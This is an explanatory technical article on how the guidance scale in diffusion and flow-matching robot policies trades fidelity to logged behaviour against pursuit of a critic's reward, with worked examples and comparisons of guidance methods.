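# Guidance scale in diffusion policies: how its strength trades fidelity to the data against pursuit of reward

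## What is a diffusion policy, and what is guidance?

A diffusion policy is a generative model that produces an agent's actions. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. Without guidance, the policy imitates its training data. Guidance shifts each step towards actions that score better on an additional signal, and the guidance scale, ρ, multiplies that shift. Researchers introduced guidance for image generation in 2021 and 2022, and it soon spread to robot control and to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

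### A robot, a block and a log of old attempts

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that has to push a T-shaped block to a target position on a table. At one point the arm can go around the block on the left or on the right, and either way works.

The state, s, is the situation at one moment, here the arm's position and the block's position and orientation. The action, a, is the next command, such as the coordinates the arm should move to. Each action produces a reward, a number that might measure how much of the target the block now covers. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting slightly less. A policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return.

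In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a fixed log of past attempts because learning by trial and error is costly or dangerous. The behaviour policy, μ, is the distribution of actions in each state that produced this log. It need not be a strategy anyone chose. For example, if a skilled operator and a clumsy one both contributed, μ is a mixture of their behaviour.

Researchers compare actions by their value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in that state, and the advantage is A = Q − V. Suppose one quarter of the logged attempts go left, with Q = 8, and three quarters go right, with Q = 6. Then V = 6.5, the advantage of going left is 1.5, and the advantage of going right is −0.5. A policy that imitates the log perfectly goes left a quarter of the time.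 A better policy would go left more often, and the log contains plenty of examples of going left to learn from.

The learner doesn't have the true Q, so it has to train a critic, a network that estimates Q from the log. The log includes leftward and rightward paths, so it can correct the critic's estimates for those. For a wild swing that no operator ever tried, the critic might return 12 because no data contradicted it. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that offline methods keep the new policy close to the old one because it can otherwise exploit Q-values that real experience never corrects.

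### Removing noise

A diffusion model is useful here because it can represent both routes when some logged attempts take the arm left around the block and others take it right. A simpler policy might output one bell-shaped distribution over actions. Fitted to the same log, that distribution would centre somewhere between the two routes, which would send the arm straight into the block.

Training takes a logged action a, draws Gaussian noise ε, and mixes them:

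a_k = α_k·a + σ_k·ε

Here k is the noise level. At low k the mixture is nearly the clean action, and at the highest level K it is nearly pure noise. A network takes the noisy action, k and the state as input and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. The loss is the squared error of that estimate.

To produce an action, the sampler draws pure noise at level K, and the network predicts the noise in it. The sampler removes part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats from level K − 1 until it reaches a clean action. The random starting point and the fresh noise determine whether the arm goes left or right on a given run. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps on the physical robot, which cut the time per decision to a tenth of a second.

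Their policy also outputs a short sequence of actions, now often called an action chunk. The robot executes part of the chunk, then plans again. If the policy drew each action independently, one action could follow the left route and the next the right, and the arm would jitter. The symbol a can stand for a single action or a chunk, and the mathematics is the same.

What makes guidance possible is a second reading of the predicted noise. The score is the gradient of the log density, here the log density of noisy actions at level k. It is an arrow with as many components as the action, and it points in the direction in which the noisy data become denser fastest. The best possible noise prediction is this arrow with its sign reversed and its length rescaled:

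ε(a_k, k, s) = −σ_k · ∇ log μ_k(a_k | s)

where μ_k is the behaviour policy after the addition of noise at level k. So a network that has only ever practised guessing noise has, in effect, learned the slope of the log density everywhere. Logarithms turn products into sums. Anyone who wants to sample from the behaviour policy multiplied by some other factor can therefore try adding that factor's gradient to the score, without retraining the network.

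### Velocity in place of noise

Many newer policies use a variant, flow matching, from Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Its usual form for policies connects noise and data by a straight line. Time t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the finished action, and a_0 now denotes the noise (diffusion papers often give that symbol to the clean sample, a common source of confusion):

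a_t = (1−t)·a_0 + t·a

The network predicts the velocity, a − a_0, and its best prediction is the average velocity over all the lines that pass through a_t. The sampler starts at random noise and follows the predicted velocity for N steps of length 1/N, without adding more noise. According to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026), the robot policy π0 switched from diffusion to flow matching, which has since become the state of the art in robotic manipulation.

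Velocity and score carry the same information. Rearranging the straight-line formula gives a − a_0 = (a_t − a_0)/t. The average noise at a given a_t is −(1−t) times the score, by the same rule as before with σ = 1−t. Substituting one into the other gives

v = a_t/t + ((1−t)/t)·score

*Multi-Bandwidth Distribution Matching Distillation* (2026) derives this formula using the average clean sample. *Guided Flows for Generative Modeling and Decision Making* (Zheng, Le and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for any Gaussian path between noise and data.

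The factor (1−t)/t equals 9 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and about 0.11 at t = 0.9. A vector added to the score therefore changes the velocity a great deal early on and very little near the end, while a vector added directly to the velocity keeps its full size throughout. As a result, two methods that both report ρ = 3 may apply quite different amounts of guidance.

### Guidance with a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted images of a chosen class, say corgis, from a model that had learned images in general. Bayes' rule says that, up to a constant, log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x), for an image x and a label y. The score for corgi images is thus the ordinary score plus the gradient of a classifier's log probability for "corgi". They trained a classifier on noisy images, so that it would work at every level, and used its gradient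 to shift each denoising step. If the unguided step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, the guided step uses the mean

m + ρ·Σ·∇ log p(y | x_k)

In terms of predicted noise, the same idea reads

ε_guided = ε(x_k) − ρ·σ_k·∇ log p(y | x_k)

Bayes' rule gives ρ = 1, but in practice that was too weak. At this scale, Dhariwal and Nichol found that the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50%, yet the images did not look like that class. The Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from real ones (lower is better), was 33.0, compared with 26.2 without guidance. A scale of 10 lowered the distance to 12.0 and raised the classifier's probability to nearly 100%, but the images were less varied. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44. Multiplying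 the gradient by ρ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power ρ, so a scale above 1 more strongly favors images to which the classifier assigns a high probability.

So large scales are as old as guidance itself, and so is the exchange of variety for a stronger signal.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, disliked the classifier for two reasons. It is an extra network, and it has to cope with noisy inputs, which rules out most ready-made ones. They also pointed out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, where small changes to an image fool a classifier without making the image any more like a corgi. Perhaps guided images scored well on classifier-based metrics for that reason. (The worry carries over to critics, which are neural networks too.)

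Their alternative trains a single diffusion model with labels and deletes the label at random in some of the training examples. The same network can then predict noise with the condition c or without it. By Bayes' rule again, the difference between the two predictions plays the part of the classifier gradient. In their notation the sampler uses

ε_guided = (1+w)·ε(x_k, c) − w·ε(x_k)

The method requires two network evaluations per step instead of one. Ho and Salimans tried 41 values of w between 0 and 4 on small ImageNet images. The best Fréchet distance, 1.55, came at w = 0.1. The Inception score, which is higher for images that a classifier can label easily, kept rising up to w = 4, where the Fréchet distance had worsened to 26.2. The best setting therefore depends on which metric one cares about.

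### Where the counting starts

Most work on decision making writes the classifier-free formula differently, with the scale on the difference between the two predictions:

ε_guided = ε(x_k) + ρ·(ε(x_k, c) − ε(x_k))

With ρ = 0, the sampler uses the unguided model and ignores the condition. With ρ = 1, it uses only the conditioned prediction. Above 1, it extrapolates. For example, if one component of the prediction is 0.2 without the condition and 0.5 with it, then ρ = 3 gives 1.1, which is beyond both predictions. Because the two weights, 1−ρ and ρ, sum to one, the same formula holds for velocities, so here a given ρ means the same thing in diffusion and flow matching.

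Ho and Salimans's w equals ρ − 1, so their w = 0 is already the conditioned model. They get their best Fréchet distance at ρ = 1.1. *ACG* (2025), a work on robot policies that follow language instructions, also uses 0 for the conditioned model. The term "no guidance" is ambiguous too. *CFG-Zero* (2025) and *CleanDiffuser* (2024), a software library for diffusion models in decision making, use it for a scale of 1, while *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, reserves "unguided" for 0. Zheng and colleagues write in one passage that weight 1 samples the unconditional distribution, although their equation gives the conditional one. A reported scale is therefore best checked against the paper's formula.

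Classifier guidance has a similar pitfall. If the underlying model is already conditioned on the label, it remains conditioned at ρ = 0, and increasing the scale adds to that existing conditioning. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best images this way, with a Fréchet distance of 4.6 at a scale of 1.

### From pictures to actions

Researchers adapted guidance to decision making by steering generation toward "high return" instead of "corgi". *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, which denoises a whole plan at once, as a table with one column of state and action for each future time step. A second network predicts the plan's return, and its gradient, multiplied by a scale, replaces the classifier's. The robot executes the first action and then plans again. Later that year, *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need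 for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the classifier-free counterpart, Decision Diffuser. It learns from plans labelled with their returns, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and at run time it generates plans conditioned on a return of 1. It denoises only the states, since sequences of motor commands are jerky and hard to model, and a separate network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. Zheng and colleagues then applied guided flow matching to offline planning and reported a tenfold reduction in computation compared with diffusion.

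Planning whole trajectories takes a lot of compute, and many later methods guide only the action. Chi and colleagues had shown that a diffusion model could generate chunks of actions directly, but their model learned purely by imitation, without reward. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, label each logged action by whether its advantage is negative, train one flow policy with and without that label, and extrapolate towards the good actions. They note that Decision Diffuser's model is about a hundred times larger than their policies. Zhou and colleagues add a critic's gradient to the velocity of an imitation policy. Some guided robot policies do not pursue reward. In *ACG*'s account of classifier-free guidance, the condition is the language instruction, and a larger scale gives that instruction more influence.

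There are also alternatives to guidance. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) lists it beside methods that build the preference for reward into training. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) compares both types of guidance with drawing N candidates from the unguided model and keeping the best. When the candidates are single actions scored by a critic, this is best-of-N. It needs no guidance scale, but it requires N samples at every decision. Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar (2025), in *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish resampling finished actions from changing the denoising process.

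### What a larger scale buys, and what it costs

Guidance is appealing partly because users can adjust the scale after training. Many offline methods fix the balance between imitation and reward in the training loss, so each new setting requires another training run. Frans and colleagues train once and try different scales on the finished network.

For the robot at the table, ρ = 0 means going left one time in four, as the operators did. Raising ρ shifts probability towards the left-hand route, and if the critic is right about that route, the return goes up. At the same time the policy loses fidelity, that is, closeness to the behaviour policy. One measure of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/μ) over the actions that the guided policy π chooses; another is how low the density of those actions is under μ. (Image researchers use "fidelity" for the quality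 of a single picture, which is close to the opposite, since they gain it by giving up coverage of the data.)

Guidance must sacrifice some fidelity to improve on μ, because a policy identical to μ can do no better than μ. But the critic learned Q from μ's actions, so its estimates become less reliable as the guided policy moves further from them. If the scale is too small, the robot keeps repeating the clumsy operator's mistakes, and if it is too large, the robot may try the wild swing that the critic rates at 12 but no operator ever made.

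## What does raising the guidance scale do in the ideal case?

This section assumes that the critic is right about every action, even the wild swing, and that the sampler draws from exactly the distribution its guidance term implies. Real critics and samplers fall short of this. Under these assumptions, one formula describes the effect of the guidance scale ρ, and a larger scale can lower the robot's return even without any error in the critic or sampler.

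### The tilted policy

Guidance adds ρ times the gradient of a log weight to the score of the behaviour policy, so the finished actions should follow

π_ρ(a | s) = μ(a | s) · w(A(s, a))^ρ / Z_ρ(s)

Here w is the weight function, which turns an advantage into a non-negative number and never decreases as the advantage increases. Z_ρ(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1. The result is the tilted policy, which Frans and colleagues call a product policy.

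The weight w = exp(A) is the easiest to analyse. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels against Z, and exp(Q) gives the same policy. For the robot at the table, going left has a Q of 8 and going right has a Q of 6, so each unit increase in the guidance scale ρ multiplies the odds of going left by e², or about 7.4. The chance of going left rises from 25% at ρ = 0 to 71% at ρ = 1, 95% at ρ = 2 and 99% at ρ = 3.

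Only the product of ρ and Q matters here, so ρ means little without the units of reward. If the designers had scored the task out of 1,000 instead of 100, a ρ one tenth as large would have had the same effect.

### A price for leaving the data

There is another way to arrive at the same policy. Suppose a designer wants high Q but charges the policy for every unit of KL divergence from μ, at a price of 1/ρ. In each state, the best policy is the one that maximises

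E_π[Q] − (1/ρ) · KL(π ‖ μ)

The solution takes one line of algebra. KL(π ‖ μ) is the average of log(π/μ) under π, and by definition μ·exp(ρQ) equals Z_ρ·π_ρ, where this Z_ρ normalises the exp(Q) form. Substituting both gives

E_π[Q] − (1/ρ) · KL(π ‖ μ) = (1/ρ) · (log Z_ρ − KL(π ‖ π_ρ))

The term log Z_ρ does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π_ρ. The guidance scale is therefore the reciprocal of the weight on the penalty for diverging from the data. At ρ = 10, one unit of divergence lowers the objective as much as losing 0.1 of expected Q.

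Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove this for generative models in general in *Are we really tilting?*, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it for policies in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Our ρ is λ in the first paper and β in the second. Frans and colleagues instead use β for the penalty, so their β is 1/ρ.

The tilted policy also solves the fixed-budget problem, in which the designer limits the KL divergence and maximises expected Q within that limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) notes that varying the penalty gives the best reward for every budget. No other method, guided or trained, can get a higher expected Q in a given state for the same divergence. The paper computes this frontier for language models on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close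 to the frontier, though at the far end it took almost 10,000 samples per prompt, and three popular training methods fell well short.

If the weight w is something other than exp(A), the same derivation holds with log w in place of Q. Guidance then maximises expected log w, which can level off while Q is still rising if w has a limited range.

This derivation covers only a single state and holds Q fixed at the Q of the behaviour policy. Frans and colleagues write the objective for whole episodes. The solution is still exponential, but it uses a different Q, which accounts for the guided policy's own later choices and the penalties they incur. A critic trained on μ's log doesn't estimate this second Q.

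### Three actions

Take a state with three actions, worth Q = 0, 1 and 2. The behaviour policy picks them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so it nearly always picks the worst one. For ρ = 1, multiply these probabilities by 1, e and e² to get 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, then divide by their sum, 1.219. Other scales work the same way:

| ρ | Chance of Q = 0 | Chance of Q = 1 | Chance of Q = 2 | Expected Q | KL from μ |
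|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 | 2.49 |

At ρ = 1 the policy still picks the worst action three times in four. The step from 2 to 3 adds about three times as much expected Q as the step from 0 to 1. Differentiating the tilted policy explains the slow start:

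d E[Q] / dρ = Var(Q)

with the average and the variance both taken under π_ρ. At ρ = 0 the variance is only 0.12, because nearly all the probability sits on one action. It reaches 0.66 at ρ = 2 and drops to 0.52 at ρ = 3, as probability starts to pile up on the best action instead.

With an exponential weight, the slope of expected Q in ρ is a variance, which can't be negative, so expected Q in a given state never falls as ρ rises. *Density-Matrix Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this identity to a quantum-style generalisation of policies, and notes that the rise stops only when every action that still has nonzero probability has the same value. *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a similar lemma for softmax policies, which result from tilting a uniform μ. For other weights, the slope is the covariance of Q and log w, which is never negative because log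 w rises with Q.

The KL divergence grows ρ times as fast as expected Q. At scale ρ, each further unit of KL therefore raises expected Q by 1/ρ, the same rate as in the previous derivation. In the table, expected Q rises by about 1.7 per unit of KL over the first increase in scale and by 0.4 over the last.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that such a table can be filled in using only unguided samples. The method is to draw many samples, score each one, weight it by exp(ρQ) and take the average. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough for their language models, but convergence slowed as the penalty shrank, because a few high-scoring samples came to dominate the average. The same problem arises in the example, where a batch of 100 unguided actions misses the best action 37% of the time, and an estimate for ρ = 3 from such a batch would be worthless.

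### Continuous actions

Robot commands are usually continuous. Let μ be a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², and let Q(a) = a, so that each unit of action earns one unit of reward. Up to a constant, the log of the tilted density is

−(a − m)²/(2σ²) + ρa = −(a − m − ρσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant

This is the same bell curve, moved along by ρσ². Expected Q rises by ρσ², and the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here is ρ²σ²/2. Eliminating ρ gives

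gain in expected Q = √(2σ² · KL)

Doubling the gain therefore quadruples the KL divergence. With σ = 0.5, a scale of 2 moves the mean by one standard deviation, for a KL of 0.5. A scale of 8 moves it by four standard deviations, for a KL of 8, and the density of μ at the shifted mean is about 1/3000 of its peak.

For an exponential weight, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain equals 1/ρ times the sum of the KL divergences from π_ρ to μ and from μ to π_ρ. In the Gaussian case the two divergences are equal, which leads to the square-root relation between gain and KL divergence. For other rewards with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a similar square root bounds the gain from above. In the three-action example, the bound is √(2·KL), which is 2.23 at ρ = 3, while the actual gain is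 1.35.

Because the shift is ρσ², the same scale also moves the mean by very different amounts in different states. In a state where all the operators did nearly the same thing, with σ = 0.1, a scale of 4 moves the mean by 0.04. In a state where they varied ten times as much, with σ = 1, it moves the mean by 4. This seems desirable, since a narrow spread leaves few examples of other actions to learn from, but it makes ρ hard to interpret as a measure of how far the policy has moved.

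A linear Q has no best action, so the mean keeps moving as ρ grows, but if Q has a peak, the mean settles there. Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the exact tilt for a reward of −(a − a*)², where a* is the best action. The mean moves a fraction 2ρσ²/(1 + 2ρσ²) of the way to a*, and the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2ρσ². For σ = 1, a scale of 1 moves the mean two thirds of the way, and a scale of 10 moves it 95% of the way and leaves 1/21 of the original variance. The exact tilt never overshoots a*, although some practical samplers do.

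### Very large scales and very rare actions

As ρ grows without limit, the tilted policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest weight among those μ can produce. If several actions tie, they share the probability in the same proportions as under μ. In the three-action example, expected Q approaches 2 and the KL divergence approaches log 100, about 4.6.

An action that μ never takes stays at probability zero, because zero times any weight is zero. This is a weak safety guarantee, because the learned policy usually gives a tiny probability to actions that no operator ever tried. A Gaussian gives every action some density, and a diffusion model that starts from Gaussian noise generally does too. A tilt can multiply these tiny probabilities by an enormous factor.

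The scale at which a rare action becomes as likely as a common one is

ρ = log(μ(common)/μ(rare)) / (Q(rare) − Q(common))

Suppose the wild swing really is worth 12, and the behaviour policy produces it one time in a million. Going left has a probability of 0.25 and a Q of 8. The two become equally likely at ρ = log(250,000)/4, or about 3.1, and at ρ = 5 the arm takes the swing more than 99.9% of the time. Making the swing a thousand times rarer raises the crossover only to ρ = 4.8, because the crossover depends on the logarithm of the swing's probability. With a perfect critic, guidance therefore finds the better action even when it is very rare in the data. If the critic's value of 12 is a mistake, guidance favours the swing just as strongly.

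Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this amplification in *PrefPI*. They define a policy's effective support as the trajectories whose density exceeds a small threshold, and they try to steer a robot outside it. A person picks the preferred trajectories from a batch, the model trains on them, and classifier-free guidance at ρ = 5 produces the next batch. On a real arm asked to carry an object higher, the maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm in three rounds, with 150 trajectories in total. Each round starts from a new distribution, and the network also generalises beyond the examples people picked, whereas a single exact tilt could only have reweighted what the first policy already did.

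### Better than the data

So far the comparison has been within one state, but a robot's performance depends on the return over the whole episode. Frans and colleagues prove that the tilted policy's expected return is also at least as high as μ's, for any weight function that is bounded, non-negative and non-decreasing in the advantage. Raising such a weight to a power ρ ≥ 0 preserves these properties, so the result holds at every guidance scale.

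The proof starts in a single state. Draw two actions, a and b, independently from μ. Whichever has the higher Q also has at least as high a weight, so the differences have the same sign:

(Q(a) − Q(b)) · (w(a) − w(b)) ≥ 0

Averaging over all such pairs and multiplying out gives 2·E[Q·w] − 2·E[Q]·E[w] ≥ 0, which is Chebyshev's sum inequality. Now divide by E[w] and rearrange:

E[Q·w] / E[w] ≥ E[Q] = V(s)

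The left side is the tilted policy's expected Q, so in every state its actions are on average at least as good as μ's.

The rest of the proof extends this to the episode. Since Q assumes that the robot goes back to μ after one action, a robot that uses the tilted policy π for one step and μ afterwards expects at least V(s). But in the next state it could use π for one more step, and by the same inequality this cannot hurt. Repeating the argument, with r for the reward at each step and γ for the discount on later rewards, gives a chain:

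V(s) ≤ E_π[r₁ + γV(s₂)] ≤ E_π[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₃)] ≤ …

In the limit, the robot uses π throughout, and the right-hand side is the return of π. This second half is the classical policy improvement theorem.

The weight doesn't have to be exponential or even smooth, because the proof uses only the ordering of the actions. The proof requires exact advantages and exact samples from the tilted policy.

### Why more is not always better

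It does not follow that the return keeps rising with ρ. An earlier version of Frans and colleagues' paper contained a theorem claiming that it does. The proof took the policy at the lower scale as the new starting point and applied the same inequality again, but it kept the advantages of μ when it needed those of the new starting policy. The current version omits the theorem and thanks a reader for pointing out an issue in a theorem of a previous draft, without saying which.

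A small example shows how the return can fall. The robot can push the block straight away for a rough placement worth 1, or it can reposition first. From the new position, a careful push earns 4 and a hasty one earns nothing. The operators repositioned half the time, but then pushed carefully only one time in five. The critic correctly rates repositioning at 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, slightly worse than pushing straight away. With w = exp(A) and no discounting, the tilted policy gives:

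| ρ | Chance of repositioning | Chance of a careful push afterwards | Expected Q at the start | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.36 |

Every scale does better than the operators, as the theorem guarantees. As the scale increases, expected Q at the start keeps rising, but the return peaks at a small scale and then falls towards 1. The 0.8 rating for repositioning is correct for the operators, but repositioning is worth nearly 4 to the guided robot because it almost always pushes carefully. Raising the scale makes the robot's actions depend more strongly on the operators' value, which is too low for the robot.

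*CausalGDP* (2026) applies the performance difference lemma to guided diffusion policies. By this lemma, the gap in return between a new policy and μ is, up to a constant, the average of μ's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. Raising ρ increases the average advantage within each state but also changes how often the robot reaches each state. In this example, nearly all the gain comes from the second state, which the robot reaches less often as ρ rises.

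Other kinds of policy improvement have the same problem. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) gives a counterexample with policies that make the greedy choice most of the time and follow an old policy otherwise. Following the old policy 10% of the time earns 0.81, while the fully greedy policy earns 0.80, leaving out a discount factor common to both.

Rho and colleagues prove that a larger scale never lowers expected utility, but their proof tilts whole trajectories, each by its own utility. In the example above, weighting whole episodes by exp(ρ × return) would give a return of 3.21 at ρ = 1 and 3.96 at ρ = 2. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their robot, like most, instead applies guidance to actions as it goes along. Diffuser and similar planners, which generate an entire plan, come closer to the trajectory version. Even for these planners, the result needs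 care when outcomes depend partly on chance, because tilting whole trajectories also favours lucky outcomes that no policy can bring about.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, distinguish greedification, which raises expected Q in each state under a given critic, from policy improvement, which raises the actual return. With an exact critic, greedification guarantees policy improvement, but the greediest step does not always produce the largest improvement. They also prove that planning across several states does at least as well as one greedy step followed by the old policy. In the example, planning would earn 4 and the greedy step earns 1.

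The usual remedy is to re-estimate Q for the improved policy and tilt again. After one round at ρ = 1, a new critic would assign repositioning a value of 3.73, and the next tilt would strongly favour it. Online reinforcement learning can repeat this indefinitely because the robot keeps collecting experience of its new behaviour. An offline learner has only the old log, which may contain few of the actions the new critic has to evaluate.

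## What does the scale multiply in each method?

In practice, a sampler needs guidance at every denoising step, including the early ones, when the action is still mostly noise. A critic trained on clean actions has had no training on such noisy inputs. The main methods handle this problem differently, so the guidance scale multiplies a different quantity in each.

### What exact guidance requires

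Suppose the target is the tilted policy at ρ = 1, which is μ(a)·w(a)/Z (leaving out the state to keep the formulas short). To sample from it, a diffusion model needs the score of the target's noisy version at each level k. The density of that noisy version is

π_k(a_k) = ∫ p(a_k | a) · μ(a) · w(a)/Z da = μ_k(a_k) · E[w(a) | a_k] / Z

Here p(a_k | a) is the Gaussian noise, and the expectation averages over the clean actions from μ that could have produced a_k. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

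score of the target = score of μ_k + ∇ log E[w(a) | a_k]

The last term is the exact guidance term. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derived it for weights of the form exp(βQ) and showed that earlier methods had used something else in its place.

In the example of the robot at the table, let p be the probability that a given noisy action came from a clean action going left, where Q = 8, rather than one going right, where Q = 6. With w = exp(Q), the logarithm is 6 + log(1 + 6.39p). Its slope in p is 6.4 when p is near 0, 2.5 at p = 0.25 and 0.9 when p is near 1. Exact guidance is therefore strong while the sample is likely to go right, and weakens once it is likely to go left. At the highest noise level, the noisy action carries almost no information about the clean one, so p is almost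 the same everywhere and the guidance term is close to zero.

Two common shortcuts are inaccurate here. The first trains a network to predict the average Q given the noisy action. That average is 6 + 2p, and its slope is 2 everywhere, which is too weak at the start and too strong at the end. The second estimates the average clean action and evaluates the critic there. The average of going left and going right is going straight into the block, and we can learn little about either route from the critic's value for that action.

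### Diffuser: the gradient of a predicted return

Diffuser, the planner from Janner and colleagues, takes the first shortcut. Its return predictor, J, learns to estimate a plan's total reward from a noisy version of the plan. The sampler works as in classifier guidance, shifting the mean m of each denoising step, whose covariance is Σ, to

m + ρ·Σ·∇J(m)

It then overwrites the plan's first state with the robot's actual state, so that the plan starts from where the robot is.

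The scale here multiplies a gradient of return, so its units are one over return. Janner and colleagues define the probability that a step is "optimal" as the exponential of its reward, so the nominal scale, ρ = 1, tilts plans by exp(return). In practice they used 0.1 on every task except one dataset from a hopping robot, where they used 0.0001. The scale also depended on the length of the plan. For a simulated running robot, they lowered it to 0.001 when they cut the plan from 32 steps to 4.

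### Contrastive energy prediction: a guidance network for noisy actions

Lu and colleagues train a network to output the exact term. Their offline reinforcement learning method uses three networks: a diffusion model that imitates the behaviour policy, a critic Q, and a guidance network f that takes a noisy action, its noise level and the state.

Training f requires several actions from the same state, but a log with continuous states usually has only one. The diffusion model, once trained, therefore generates K "support" actions for each logged state. Support actions are also used to train the critic, which estimates the next state's value by averaging Q over the support actions there, giving more weight to those with higher Q.

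Each training step for the guidance network then works as follows:

1. Give each of the K support actions a label equal to its share of the total exp(βQ). For two actions with Q = 8 and Q = 6 and β = 1, the labels are 0.88 and 0.12.
2. Add noise of the same level to all K actions.
3. Calculate f for each noisy action, and convert the outputs into shares in the same way, using exp(f).
4. Adjust f to bring its shares closer to the labels, using the cross-entropy loss common in classification.

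At low noise the two actions are distinguishable, so f can reproduce 0.88 and 0.12. At high noise they are not, and f fits best by giving them nearly equal shares. Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a large enough network, the gradient of f is the exact guidance term. Comparing actions within a group is enough because adding a constant to f does not change its gradient. The proof covers labels that are not divided by the group's total. Dividing introduces some bias, which shrinks as K grows, but without it a single spike in the critic's output could dominate training. Lu and colleagues also tried regressing exp(f) directly on exp(βQ), which is also exact in theory, but with a noisy critic it was so unstable that it tended to do worse than the inexact squared-error method.

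The sampler adds ρ·∇f to the score. β is fixed when f is trained, but ρ can be changed afterwards. The two are not interchangeable, because β is inside the expectation and ρ is outside it. In the example, doubling ρ doubles the slope at every p, from 6.4 to 12.8 near p = 0 and from 2.5 to 4.9 at p = 0.25. Doubling β instead raises the slopes to 53.6 and 3.7. On two-dimensional toy problems, changing β alone was enough. For images and robot control, Lu and colleagues also needed a larger ρ, and they suspect that their network was not expressive enough to learn the sharper targets that a high β produces.

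On the locomotion tasks of D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, the method scored 86.6 on average, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. This is weak evidence for exact guidance, because Diffuser also differs in planning whole trajectories. Lu and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the guidance. Their contrastive training beat the average-Q shortcut, which beat evaluating the critic at the average clean action.

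### Q-Guided Flow: the critic's gradient at an estimated clean action

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless build on the shortcut that did worst in that test. Their method, Q-Guided Flow, needs only a flow policy trained by imitation and an ordinary critic trained on clean actions. The sampler starts from noise and repeats four operations, ten times in their experiments:

1. Calculate the imitation policy's velocity v at the current noisy action a_t.
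2. Take one large step along it to the end, â = a_t + (1−t)·v.
3. Calculate the critic's gradient at that point, g = ∇Q(s, â).
4. Move a_t by one small step of size 1/N along v + ρ·g.

If the velocity is perfect, â is the average clean action given a_t, because adding (1−t)(a − a_0) to the straight-line formula (1−t)·a_0 + t·a gives a. The large step is used only to find a point where the critic's gradient is more trustworthy. The sampler itself moves in small steps and recalculates â each time, so an estimate that starts between the two routes can end up on one of them later.

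The chain rule gives the gradient of Q(â) with respect to a_t as g multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of â with respect to a_t. Q-Guided Flow replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, which avoids differentiating through the velocity network. This assumes that moving the noisy action by some amount moves the final action by the same amount, which isn't true in general, particularly early on.

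### Comparing gradient estimators

Zhou and colleagues compare this estimator with several others. The simplest uses the critic's gradient at the noisy action, ∇Q(s, a_t), even though the critic has never been trained on such inputs. In a one-dimensional example with three clusters of actions, and Q falling with distance from the best action, this gradient led to the wrong action at all three scales they tried. Another estimator runs the remaining denoising chain from a_t to a finished action and differentiates through every step. It reached the best action in the same example but was unstable at higher scales in another.

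They also measured how much each gradient's direction changed after a slight perturbation of a_t, averaging over 20 tasks. Q-Guided Flow's gradient changed direction the least. Restoring the Jacobian made the direction change more, as did running the full chain to find the clean action, even without differentiating through the chain.

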